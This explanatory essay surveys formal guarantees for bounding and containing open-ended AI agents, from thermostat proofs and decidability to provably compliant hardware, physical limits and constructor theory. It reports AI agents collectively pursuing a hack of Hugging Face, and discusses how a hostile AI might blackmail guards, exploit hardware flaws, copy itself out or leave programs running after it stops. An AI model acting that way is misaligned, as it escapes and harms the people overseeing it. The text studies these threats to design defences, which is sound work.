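# Formal guarantees for bounding and containing open-ended AI agents

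## What a formal guarantee is and what makes an agent open-ended

A formal guarantee is a statement, proved from stated assumptions, that a specific property holds for a specific class of systems. For example, control engineers can prove that a controller will keep a drone or robot inside a given region as long as its motors and sensors perform as described. AI safety researchers want to know whether anything comparable is possible for AI agents, which are systems that observe their surroundings and choose actions that affect them. The difficult case is an open-ended agent, which keeps producing behaviour nobody has seen before. Some researchers think that mathematics, or principles modelled on physics, can still set limits on such an agent. Others have published proofs that they interpret as ruling this out.

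Testing provides weaker assurance than a formal guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper arguing for guarantees, gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without human intervention. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, but only on roads like the ones it drove. That estimate may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. Similarly, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A guarantee covers every case its assumptions allow, including cases nobody thought to test, but someone has to state those assumptions, and they have to be true.

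### Five elements of a guarantee

Judging a guarantee requires identifying five things: the property, the class of systems it covers, the assumptions, the horizon (the number of steps or length of time) and the strength (whether the promise is certain, probable or only estimated). A thermostat illustrates all five.

*DesCert* (2022), a study of how to certify safety-critical software, works through the thermostat example. The thermostat should keep a room between a low and a high limit. It switches the heater on when the reading falls below a threshold, which is set some margin above the low limit. The reading can be off by up to ε degrees, the room cools by at most ρ degrees a second, and the heater takes up to τ seconds to respond. At worst, the sensor reads ε degrees too warm, so the room is already ε degrees below the threshold when the thermostat registers the fall, and it cools by another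 ρτ degrees before the heater responds. It follows, without any need to observe the room, that a margin of at least ε + ρτ keeps the room from falling below the low limit, provided that the heater, once on, warms the room faster than the room loses heat. With a sensor error of half a degree, cooling of a hundredth of a degree a second and a delay of 0.7 seconds, the margin has to be at least 0.507 degrees.

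Different properties guarantee different things. *HyLTL* (2013) introduces a formal language for such requirements and gives as examples "the room stays between 15 and 25 degrees" and "whenever the heater comes on, it eventually goes off". A broken heater that never comes on satisfies the second requirement, even if the room freezes.

The class of systems matters just as much. The argument about the margin used only the switching rule, so it covers every thermostat that follows that rule, regardless of who made it or how its program works, but not one that learns its own rule from the household's habits.

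Most of the risk lies in the assumptions. This thermostat fails in a room that starts out too hot, because it can heat but not cool. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests a worse failure, in which the thermostat's output is connected to an air conditioner and every fall in temperature triggers more cooling. The switching rule is the same and the proof is still valid, but the proof assumes that the output controls a heater. Agents built on language models have the same problem. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that once such an agent leaves the operating conditions it was certified for, every later guarantee lapses, however capable the agent is.

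The time horizon matters once the system is subject to chance. Suppose that random draughts disturb the room. *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates* (2019) uses a common method, which is to find a function of the room's state that is never negative, is at most γ at the start, is at least 1 in every forbidden state, and rises on average by no more than c per step. The chance of reaching a forbidden state within T steps is then at most γ + cT. If γ is 0.01 and c is 0.001, this bound is 6% for 50 steps. At 990 steps it reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything, although the room may still be comfortable.

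The strength of a guarantee is easy to misread because different kinds of guarantee can have similar numbers. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) derives a controller that keeps three rooms between 17 and 21 degrees for 50 steps with probability at least 0.95. It also reports 500 simulated runs of 100 steps, none of which left the range. The 0.95 is a proved bound, while the simulations provide only an estimate, though over twice the horizon. Without the controller, the provable bound drops to 0, which guarantees nothing but doesn't mean the rooms are certain to overheat. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) also reports 95%, for one room over 300 minutes, but that figure is the confidence in a result computed from sampled data.

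### What a finite record can settle

Some properties are inherently harder to guarantee than others. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) sets out the distinction between safety and liveness properties, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport drew informally and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made exact. In computer science, safety properties have the form "the system never does X", and a finite record of the system's behavior can refute them by showing one occurrence of X. Liveness properties have the form "the system eventually does Y", which no finite record can refute because Y may still happen. This sense of "safety" is narrower than the everyday one, which Dalrymple and colleagues and most writers on AI prefer.

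Neither kind is much use alone. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) points out that code that does nothing satisfies every safety requirement, and that people seldom want an answer merely "eventually". They want it within a set time, such as two seconds, and adding that deadline makes it possible to refute the guarantee from a finite record.

Watching a system run can refute a claim about it, but approving the system beforehand requires a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a system meets a specification. The specification is a mathematical statement of acceptable behaviour or effects. A verifier is *sound* if it never approves a system that lacks the property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a verifier that rejects every system is sound. A *certificate* is finite, machine-checkable evidence for a property. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe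 program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a simple example. The certificate that a program performs a forbidden operation is the number of steps after which it does so, and a machine can check it by running the program for that many steps. Certificates can be quick to check but very hard to find.

A question is *decidable* if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time. A property is *confirmable* if some procedure eventually confirms every true case and never confirms a false one, though it may search forever on a false case. "This program performs the forbidden operation" is confirmable, because one can run the program and wait for the operation to occur. "This program never performs it" is not confirmable for programs in general. If it were, one could run both searches side by side until one succeeded, which would make the question decidable. It is undecidable because no algorithm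 can tell for every program whether it will ever stop, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

This rules out a method that certifies every harmless program, but a particular harmless program may still have a proof, as the thermostat does. A time limit makes the question decidable, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must, on some programs, work for about as long as it would take to run them to the limit.

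### Bounding and containment

*Bounding* limits what an agent will choose, or how strongly it optimises. *Containment* limits which effects an agent can have outside a boundary, whatever it chooses. The thermostat's switching rule is an example of bounding, and a fuse that cuts the heater's power at 25 degrees is an example of containment. Proving something about the rule requires studying the controller, whereas proving something about the fuse requires studying only the fuse and the wiring, so the result holds even for a learning controller that nobody understands. However, the fuse prevents only one bad outcome. It doesn't affect the controller's choices below 25 degrees, so it can't ensure that the room is warm enough.

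*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies containment to an AI agent that books a family's trip. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated 7 out of 10 or better. Before each operation, it must supply a proof that the operation respects these terms, and a separate program runs the operation only if the proof is valid. In the paper's example, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agent's owner a commission. The contract does not change the agent's motives, but the booking fails because the hotel lacks a qualifying rating. Because the guarantee does not depend on the agent's character, it holds for every agent, including a hostile one, provided that the agent has no other way to act on whatever the contract protects.

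A bound fails when the agent doesn't match the proof's description of it, which is a real concern if the agent keeps changing. Containment fails when the boundary has a gap, or when something that is harmless under the rules does damage outside the boundary.

### Kinds of guarantee

The proposals for guaranteeing the behaviour of AI agents use six kinds of guarantee. One of them involves *regret*, which is the gap between what the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) achieves and what the best available policy would have achieved.

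| Kind | What it promises | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Resource limit | The agent cannot use more than a set amount of time, energy, computing power or money | Whatever the agent does within the limit |
| Logical proof | The property follows from the system's definition alone | Whatever the formal statement omits, and faults in the machine that runs the system |
| Proof relative to a model | The property holds wherever the world behaves as the model describes | Every respect in which the world departs from the model |
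| Bound on probability | The chance of a violation is no higher than a stated figure | Which cases will go wrong, and how badly |
| Bound on regret | The agent falls short of the best policy by no more than a stated amount | Harm that the best policy would do as well, and any single disaster that fits within the allowance |
| Heuristic estimate | Tests or partial analysis suggest a figure | How far off the figure may be |

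Strength is one of the five elements of a guarantee, and comparing it is meaningful only when the other four stay the same, so the table should not be read as a ranking. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by strength from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1, a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read and check at level 10. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) argues that logical, statistical and procedural guarantees do not lie on a single scale, and that a proof of a narrow requirement is not stronger than a statistical guarantee about a broad one. This seems right, because anyone can reach certainty by narrowing the property. A proof that a chatbot never prints one particular sentence is certain, but it is nearly useless compared with a 99% bound on harmful medical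 advice.

### What makes an agent open-ended

"Open-ended" has had many loose meanings, mostly in the study of artificial life and evolution. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer an exact one. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, which may be designs, proofs or ways of playing a game. An observer studies the artefacts up to time t and uses them to predict the one that will appear at a later time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the size of the observer's error, and E for its average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

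- Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In plain words, an observer who stops studying will eventually meet something harder to predict than anything so far, and an observer who keeps studying predicts better. The first condition excludes a television showing random static, which is learnable but offers nothing new once the observer has learned that it is static. The second excludes a television that keeps jumping to arbitrary, unrelated channels, which is always new, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next.

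A finished chess engine is not open-ended for an observer able to model it, because its program no longer changes and it eventually stops surprising the observer. Training a game-playing program, however, can be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues count the training of AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself, as open-ended for human experts, because it kept finding strategies that the experts had not foreseen and could then learn from. An open-ended agent is more like a program in training than a finished engine.

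Whether a system meets the definition depends on who is watching and for how long. An aircraft design that teaches a student something is incomprehensible to a mouse and already familiar to a far more advanced engineer. AdA, an agent that learns tasks in simulated three-dimensional worlds, stopped showing much that was new after about a month of training, so it counts as open-ended over that period but not over longer ones.

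Novelty in this sense makes an agent hard to predict, but an unpredictable agent can still have limits. For example, it could keep surprising mathematicians with new theorems without ever exceeding its budget. However, novelty threatens any guarantee based on past behaviour, because the errors in a forecast made at time t keep growing.

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues judged that the large AI models of the day were not open-ended because developers trained them on fixed bodies of data, though they allowed that retraining and the use of context could change this. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts agents built on such models with older autonomous software, which carries out a policy that a programmer set before deployment. Current agents decide what to do while running, based on goals, observations and memory, so designers can no longer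 list an agent's behaviours in advance and check them one by one. This does not establish that the agents are open-ended in the strict sense, which would require measuring an observer's errors over time.

The agents also act for longer, and not always on human instructions. Levine reports that by May 2026, AI systems succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about sixteen hours. In 2019, they reached that success rate only on tasks that take a person seconds. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Foster notes that any agent anyone builds still has a limited set of actions, interfaces, permissions and computing power, but hackers try to get around permissions.

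## The case for relying on physical law and hard resource limits

A clever enough agent may find a way around the permissions it is given. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes to base safety on limits that no agent can get around. The proposal is designed for the worst case, an AI system that is hostile and far more capable than the people guarding it. Such a system could bribe or blackmail its guards and find flaws in their software. But it could not prove a false theorem, because no valid proof of one exists, and it could not break a law of physics. Both limits hold at every level of intelligence, so a defence that relied on them alone would not weaken as the adversary improved. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023) describes the goal as making harm impossible "according to the laws of physics".

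In an online discussion, Omohundro gives a small example of a physical limit. A weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k obeys the equation m d²x/dt² = −kx, where x is its distance from its resting point. Its total energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², therefore never changes. The first term cannot be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). With one joule of energy and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the weight stays within 10 centimetres of its resting point. Unlike the bound for a room with random draughts, which grew weaker with every step, this one holds forever. It assumes that nobody pushes the weight, since a push would add energy.

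### From proofs about code to locks on machines

The proposal starts with *proof-carrying code*, a technique the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. A program comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a specification, and the computer checks the proof before it runs the program. Checking a proof can be quick even if finding it was hard. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the proof language Metamath that is only 300 lines long and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People then need to understand only the specification and the checker, so an untrusted AI system may write the program and the proof, but it must not write the checker.

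Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that large neural networks lend themselves to such proofs. They would use networks to discover methods and then have AI tools rewrite those methods as ordinary code. In a small example that Tegmark describes, he and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automated tool turned what the network had learned into Python code. They then proved, in the verification language Dafny, that the code adds all numbers correctly. However, most of what a language model does lacks the short, exact specification that addition has.

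Writing the proofs is a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2023. Human experts had already verified some large programs, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, but *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) notes that this takes immense effort. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether language models could write code and prove that it met a given specification. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in the proof language Dafny but only 27% in Lean, another proof language. Less than a year later, Kan (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, reported that an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 had proved, without human help, all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a logic for verifying programs that run in parallel. In both studies, people had already decided what needed proving.

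A proof about one program is little use if the computer will also run unproved programs. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want *provably compliant hardware*, such as a GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI systems) that runs only programs with a valid proof. They compare this restriction to a law of physics, because software could no more run forbidden code on such hardware than people can build a perpetual motion machine.

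The comparison is reliable only if the chip behaves as its designer intended, and physical law doesn't guarantee that. In an attack called Rowhammer, which Omohundro discusses, software accesses certain memory cells so often that nearby bits flip, which should be impossible under the chip's digital design. Tegmark and Omohundro list tamper detection, reliable sensors and a general theory of provable hardware among the open problems. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that could enforce rules on it. Tampering would wipe the secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (June 2025) described such modules as still conceptual.

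*Provable contracts* extend proof checking from programs to physical actions. Secure hardware sits between the agent and a device, such as a drone or a DNA synthesiser, and blocks any action that lacks a valid proof. *Provable meta-contracts* would control changes to the contracts, for example by requiring a vote. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro stresses that the hardware checking the proofs has to be secure, but the agent and the hardware it runs on can be untrustworthy.

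Tegmark and Omohundro describe how the parts would work together in a case where terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. The data centre's GPUs would not run an uncertified program, the design software would not output a design without proof that it was safe for humans, the DNA synthesiser would not make the virus, and the drones would not take off. The attackers would have to get past all of these safeguards.

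Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that probably nothing else can work. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so they argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. The theorem doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a proof may exist but be too long for anyone to find. Just 300 bits of memory have 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The adversary's search for a flaw may be equally hopeless. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe, although only a proof can make people certain that it is safe.

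### Limits on when and where AI can run

Some limits are much easier to specify than "do no harm". Tegmark and Omohundro suggest giving programs an expiry date, which hardware with a secure clock would enforce, and building chips that work only in approved places. They also suggest chips that need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep running, an idea they credit to Anthony Aguirre. If the tokens expire quickly, whoever issues them can stop the supply and so shut down every AI system that depends on them.

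Location limits have progressed furthest politically. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) describes location checks as a key proposal for enforcing US export controls. The Chip Security Act would require such checks to prevent smuggling to China. In November 2026, it was one of three chip-security bills that the Senate might include in its annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the requirements "potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Congressman Bill Foster that it could meet them.

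The strictest option in the bill is for chips to signal their location. Timing a chip's reply to a message would base this check on physical law. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond of sending the message must come from no more than 150 kilometres away. This locates whatever holds the chip's secret key, so it locates the chip only if nobody can copy the key.

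### Bounds on speed, force and reach

Tegmark and Omohundro use hardware mainly to enforce proofs about software and actions. Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, wants physical limits that hold whatever the software does. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), Young argues against relying on software alone because an AI system can't feasibly verify that it has understood its rules, and no set of rules fully captures a concept such as harm.

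The first reason rests on a theorem, which Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, sets out in detail. Suppose that a system's rules contain n ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, and that only some combinations of meanings are compatible. Is there a choice of meanings that satisfies every constraint? Young gives an example with three terms:

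- "Helpful" means either doing what users ask or serving their best interests.
- "Honest" means either not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions.
- "Privacy" means either not sharing data or not recording conversations.

Doing what users ask requires recording conversations, because good answers require the conversation history. Correcting misconceptions requires serving users' best interests, because corrections may go against what users asked for. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints.

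Young proves that the general problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for a large class of hard problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The proof translates 3-SAT, one of these hard problems, into a set of rules. Each true-or-false variable becomes a term with two meanings, and each condition on three variables becomes a constraint on three terms.

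The theorem is correct, but Young draws too much from it. NP-completeness concerns how hard the worst cases become as n grows. In the example, each constraint links only two terms, and such problems can be solved quickly at any size. Even with harder constraints, 20 ambiguous terms have only about a million combinations, and a computer could check them all once, before anyone used the system. Tegmark and Omohundro note that by 2000, engineers routinely used programs that solve this type of problem to check chip designs. An AI system could therefore answer quickly and still have verified its rules completely, contrary to what Young suggests. A bigger problem is that a consistent reading of the rules may still not be what their writers meant.

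The case for physical limits doesn't depend on this theorem. Young proposes to bound an agent's speed, force and "operational reach", and compares these bounds to a circuit breaker, which responds to the current regardless of the software's goals. The paper gives no figures, mechanisms or proofs, but ordinary engineering can supply some. An electric motor's turning force is proportional to its current. Suppose a motor produces 0.1 newton-metres per ampere and its power supply can't deliver more than 10 amperes. Driving a half-metre arm through a 50:1 gearbox, it can push steadily with at most 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kilograms. A moving arm can strike harder than it can push, so its speed also needs a limit, which the supply voltage can set. Bolting the arm to the floor limits its reach.

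Other researchers also want limits outside the model. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, points out that text filters don't check whether a movement is within the limits of the hardware and surroundings. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that even a well-trained model can fail in unfamiliar situations, and that with training alone, nothing would stop the unsafe action.

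The forum post *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* objects that keeping robots from bumping into people is a solved problem, and that doing so leaves the AI model's decisions unguarded. Google's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) likewise treats limits on contact force as only one part of safety. Its tests include an instruction to balance on a chair to reach a mug, which the model should recognise as dangerous. A robot could give a person this advice without exceeding any limit on its speed, force or reach.

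### What a kilowatt allows

Physics also limits computation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the minimum is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A computer that uses one kilowatt, or 1,000 joules a second, can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²³ bits a second at that temperature, however good its design or intelligent its software.

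This bound is useful in cryptography. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. If each guess erases at least one bit, a one-kilowatt computer needs about 10⁴⁶ years to try them all. More intelligence doesn't speed up that search, though it may help an attacker find a flaw in the cipher or steal the key.

Landauer's limit is far too loose to be a useful bound on AI. Suppose a one-kilowatt AI chip performs 10¹⁶ operations a second and erases a thousand bits in each. The limit would allow it to erase 35,000 times as many bits with the same power. The limit also applies only to erasing information. Reversible computers, which keep enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle compute while erasing very little.

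Landauer's limit is even less useful as a limit on harm. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a report that for 15 years, the code that prevented an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. Even if each guess erased a million bits, Landauer's limit would let a one-kilowatt computer try all 10⁸ eight-digit codes in less than a billionth of a second. The damage the right code can do doesn't depend on how many guesses it took to find.

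Engineers can set much tighter limits on other quantities. The values below are only illustrations.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth: 1,000 bits a second leaving the computer | Copying out a one-terabyte AI model, which would take about 250 years | Sending a harmful message of 1,000 characters, which takes 8 seconds |
| Actuator force: 100 newtons | Lifting a 20-kilogram load without a lever or other aid | Pressing a button |
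| Energy: one kilowatt-hour in total | Running a one-kilowatt computer for more than an hour | Raising a one-tonne weight by more than 300 metres |
| Running time: one hour | Any plan that needs the agent itself to keep acting for days | Starting a program on another computer that continues after the agent stops |

These limits are easy to check because each depends on one measurable quantity. The bandwidth limit is especially valuable because it prevents a large model from escaping, as long as the limit covers every channel out of the computer. None of these limits distinguishes a harmful message or button press from a harmless one.

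### Programming languages that limit running time

A timer can stop a program after an hour, but some programming languages can guarantee, before the program starts, a limit on how quickly its running time grows as its input gets longer. They use a type system, which checks the program's text against a set of rules and rejects any program that breaks them. In *resource-typed* programming, these rules track how often a program uses each piece of data.

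The approach comes from linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. In ordinary logic, a fact remains available after someone uses it. If one euro buys a coffee and one euro buys a tea, a careless translation into ordinary logic implies that a person with one euro can have both. In linear logic, buying the coffee uses up the euro. Anything a program may copy needs a special mark.

Uncontrolled copying can make a program's running time grow exponentially. A program that doubles its data at each of 100 steps ends up with about 10³⁰ times as much data. Girard's *light linear logic* prevents this by dividing a program into layers and restricting how copying in one layer can affect another. Every program that light linear logic accepts runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. *P-time Completeness of Light Linear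 Logic and its Nondeterministic Extension* proves the converse, that light linear logic can express every polynomial-time function. Baillot and Mazza (2008), in *Linear Logic by Levels and Bounded Time Complexity*, develop a more flexible version with the same complexity guarantees.

These theorems are compatible with the undecidability of the halting problem because the type checker, though sound, rejects some programs that would have finished quickly. Polynomial time can still be long. If the number of steps is the cube of the input's length, an input of a million items takes 10¹⁸ steps, or about 30 years at a billion steps a second. A program can also do a lot of harm in very little time. For example, deleting every file on a disk takes time roughly proportional to the number of files.

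*AI Safety Through Operational Physics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes limiting the harm agents can do by limiting their resources. Its agents would use up resources whenever they reason or act, and would have to use some to criticise a plan before carrying it out. The post presents several theorems about such agents, and appears under the forum's notice against work that relies on language models.

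The central theorem is that an agent with finite resources can do only a bounded amount of harm. The proof assumes that an action using r units of resources does at most f(r) harm, where f is some increasing function, which is already most of what needs proving. It then assumes that the harm from several actions can't exceed f of their combined resources, which is false for many increasing functions. If f(r) = √r, two actions using one unit each can do 2 units of harm, but f(2) is only about 1.4. Repairing this step would not help much, because f could still be enormous, since one unit of resources may be enough to start an epidemic.

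The post's only established guarantee is the one on running time. It also claims to prove that its agents can't create *mesa-optimisers*, a term that usually means learned systems with goals of their own. The post instead defines them as new agents above a certain size relative to their creator, and asserts without adequate derivation that creating one requires exponential resources. But copying a program takes time proportional to its length, and light linear logic can express any polynomial-time function, including one that writes out a copy of an agent. The twelvefold reduction in safety violations that the post reports is at most an estimate for simple tasks, such as moving around a 10 × 10 grid.

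### Small actions with large effects

*Toward a Universal Law of AI Safety*, another forum post, states the intuition behind many resource limits. It argues that no person can end humanity because nobody can convert enough energy into action fast enough. But an agent doesn't have to supply the energy itself. A burning match releases about a thousand joules, yet it can start a forest fire that releases far more. A virus copies itself using its hosts' cells. A short command can open a dam's floodgates, and a persuasive message can get thousands of people to act. An agent may set off any of these processes while staying within all of its limits.

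Tegmark and Omohundro's reply is to limit the dangerous equipment as well as the agent. They would secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, followed by the GPUs that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and their supply chains. A lock on a DNA synthesiser limits what anyone can make with it, whether the request comes from a simple program, a superintelligent agent or a person whom the agent has deceived. They also suggest that some equipment should destroy its dangerous materials if it detects an intruder, though they acknowledge that attackers could trigger this deliberately to disable the equipment.

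This is a good reply for equipment that is rare, dangerous and easy to identify. It is much weaker for matches, messages and ordinary computers, which are everywhere and have many harmless uses. Even a lock on a DNA synthesiser requires someone to specify which sequences are dangerous, so it narrows the problem of defining harm but doesn't remove it. Every machine that can make those sequences also needs a lock, including those already in laboratories, because an attacker needs only one without a lock.

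## The case for physics-like laws of intelligent agents

Locks, fuses and power limits work on one machine at a time. Some researchers hope for more general laws that every agent obeys, whoever built it and whatever it is made of, just as every heat engine obeys the laws of thermodynamics. An engine that takes in heat at 500 K and releases waste heat at 300 K can turn at most 1 − 300/500, or 40%, of the heat it takes in into work. This limit applies to any engine, including ones nobody has invented yet, so an engineer can reject a claim of 50% efficiency at those temperatures without studying the design.

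The usual model for such a law is the impossibility of perpetual motion. If an inventor claims that a machine with a billion gears will do useful work forever without fuel, we can reject the claim using conservation of energy instead of calculating the force on every gear. A similar law would be especially valuable for open-ended agents, because nobody would have to foresee their behaviour. However, a law that applied to every agent wouldn't necessarily make any of them safe, just as thermodynamics limits the efficiency of every engine without preventing engines from injuring people.

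### Possible and impossible tasks

The physicist David Deutsch has proposed rebuilding physics around statements like "perpetual motion is impossible." *Constructor theory*, which he developed with the physicist Chiara Marletto, describes which transformations are possible and which are impossible, whereas physicists usually predict what a system will do from its state at one moment and the laws by which that state changes.

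The basic unit of constructor theory is the *task*, a list of inputs and what each should become. The task of flipping a switch, for example, is {on → off, off → on}. A *constructor* is anything that performs a task and can then perform it again, such as a catalyst or a factory robot. A task is possible if the laws of physics set no limit on how accurately and reliably a constructor could perform it. Vedral's *A Kibitzer in the Game of Constructors* compares constructors to 3D printers that can make anything the laws of physics don't prohibit.

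Deutsch treats the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine as fundamental and requires the other laws to be consistent with it, whereas most physicists would say the machine is impossible because of the laws that govern its parts. Deutsch and Marletto also define information in terms of tasks. An object can carry information if it is possible to switch it between at least two states and to copy its state to another object. A torch can send Morse code because one person can turn it on and off and another can record whether it is on. The definition applies equally to ink and transistors.

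Two features of the theory seem promising for AI. First, its explanations don't depend on what a system is made of. Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of dominoes that tests whether 641 is prime, in which a certain domino falls only if the computer finds a divisor. That domino stays up because 641 is prime, and the same explanation works for a computer made of transistors. Second, physicists can apply the theory to systems whose exact laws they don't know. For example, they have used it to work out what properties gravity must have if it can entangle two quantum objects, although they have no agreed theory of quantum gravity. AI safety researchers likewise want to reason about systems that don't exist yet.

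The theory has had limited success within physics. Critics point out that physics already has many statements of impossibility, such as the Pauli exclusion principle, which prevents two electrons from sharing a quantum state. They also doubt that probabilities, which many safety guarantees depend on, could be derived just from what is possible and impossible.

### A straight line that must stay below 0.95

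A LessWrong post explores whether constructor theory could help with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers can calculate a neural network's output for any input, but they also want to know what it could do with inputs they have never tried and, ideally, to show that some outputs are impossible.

The post's toy example is a model that uses a straight line, y = Wx + b, to predict a number y from a number x between 0 and 1. In the training data, y is roughly equal to x, and x never exceeds 0.9. Any output above 0.95 would be a disaster. Ordinary training gives W ≈ 1 and b ≈ 0. Tests with x below 0.9 reveal no problem, but for x = 0.99 the model outputs 0.99.

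The post's remedy is to train the model under the constraint W + b < 0.95. If W is positive, the line is highest at x = 1, where its value is W + b, so no input can produce a dangerous output. Training now gives roughly W = 0.9 and b = 0.04, for a maximum of 0.94. The constraint makes the model less accurate. At x = 0.9, it predicts 0.85 instead of 0.9.

The condition isn't sufficient. If W is negative, the line is highest at x = 0, where its value is b. With W = −1 and b = 1.5, W + b is only 0.5, but the model outputs 1.4 at x = 0.1. Also requiring b < 0.95 fixes this, because a straight line reaches its highest value at one end of the interval. Training on this data wouldn't make W negative, but a guarantee that relied on that would again depend on the data.

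The author gave up on the project mainly because bad outcomes share no simple mathematical feature. Every perpetual motion machine would violate the same few principles, whatever its design, but an AI system could cause harm in ways as different as deceiving a user, leaking a password or designing a virus. Anyone who could define all such outcomes would already have solved much of the alignment problem, whether or not they used constructor theory.

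The toy case supports this diagnosis because the limit is easy to enforce. Without changing W or b, a developer could add a line of code that replaces any output above 0.95 with 0.95. This is containment rather than bounding, and it works for a neural network of any size without reducing accuracy on the training data. However, the developer must know exactly which outputs to forbid.

The author also found few tools to borrow from constructor theory. He or she had hoped for general theorems that connect an impossibility to the laws that would bring it about, since nobody can find the right condition for a network with billions of parameters just by inspection. But constructor theory's results concern particular questions in physics. Restating all of AI research in terms of possible and impossible tasks would be as ambitious as restating physics, and someone would still have to list the tasks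 that should be impossible.

Another difference is that conservation of energy applies to every machine, including a hostile inventor's, whereas a condition on W and b applies only to models whose developers impose it. Constructor theory can't supply a ban on harm, because a constructor, as Vedral describes it, can make anything that physics doesn't prohibit, including viruses and bombs.

*Instrumental convergence without agency* also applies constructor theory to AI safety, but it tries to predict behaviour rather than rule it out. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The essay argues that systems that persist in more than an elementary way must have certain organisational features, whether or not they are agents, and that a looser form of instrumental convergence follows.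 If this is right, people have a reason to expect trouble from some agents, but the argument doesn't limit how much trouble those agents could cause.

### Work per unit of information

Other researchers have tried to derive bounds on agents from physical quantities. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines an agent's intelligence as the ratio

χ = W / I,

where W is the work that the agent causes in its surroundings and I is the information that it processes irreversibly, for example by overwriting its memory. Fagan measures information in nats. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.69, nats.

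Fagan calculates W by comparing what happens when the agent acts with what would have happened if it had stayed passive. The difference includes energy that the agent releases as well as energy that it supplies. If an agent sends a command that opens a dam, and a million tonnes of water falls 100 metres, all of the roughly 10¹² joules released count towards W. None of that energy would count if the dam had burst on its own.

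The theory's main bound generalises Landauer's limit on the energy cost of erasing information. Suppose an agent merges several distinguishable states, with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, into one. The energy cost is at least

E = −Fα(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₘ ln pₘ).

For a system that gives off heat, F is the temperature, α is Boltzmann's constant, and the formula gives Landauer's limit. Fagan argues that the same formula applies to systems that give off other conserved quantities, such as angular momentum, with other values of F and α.

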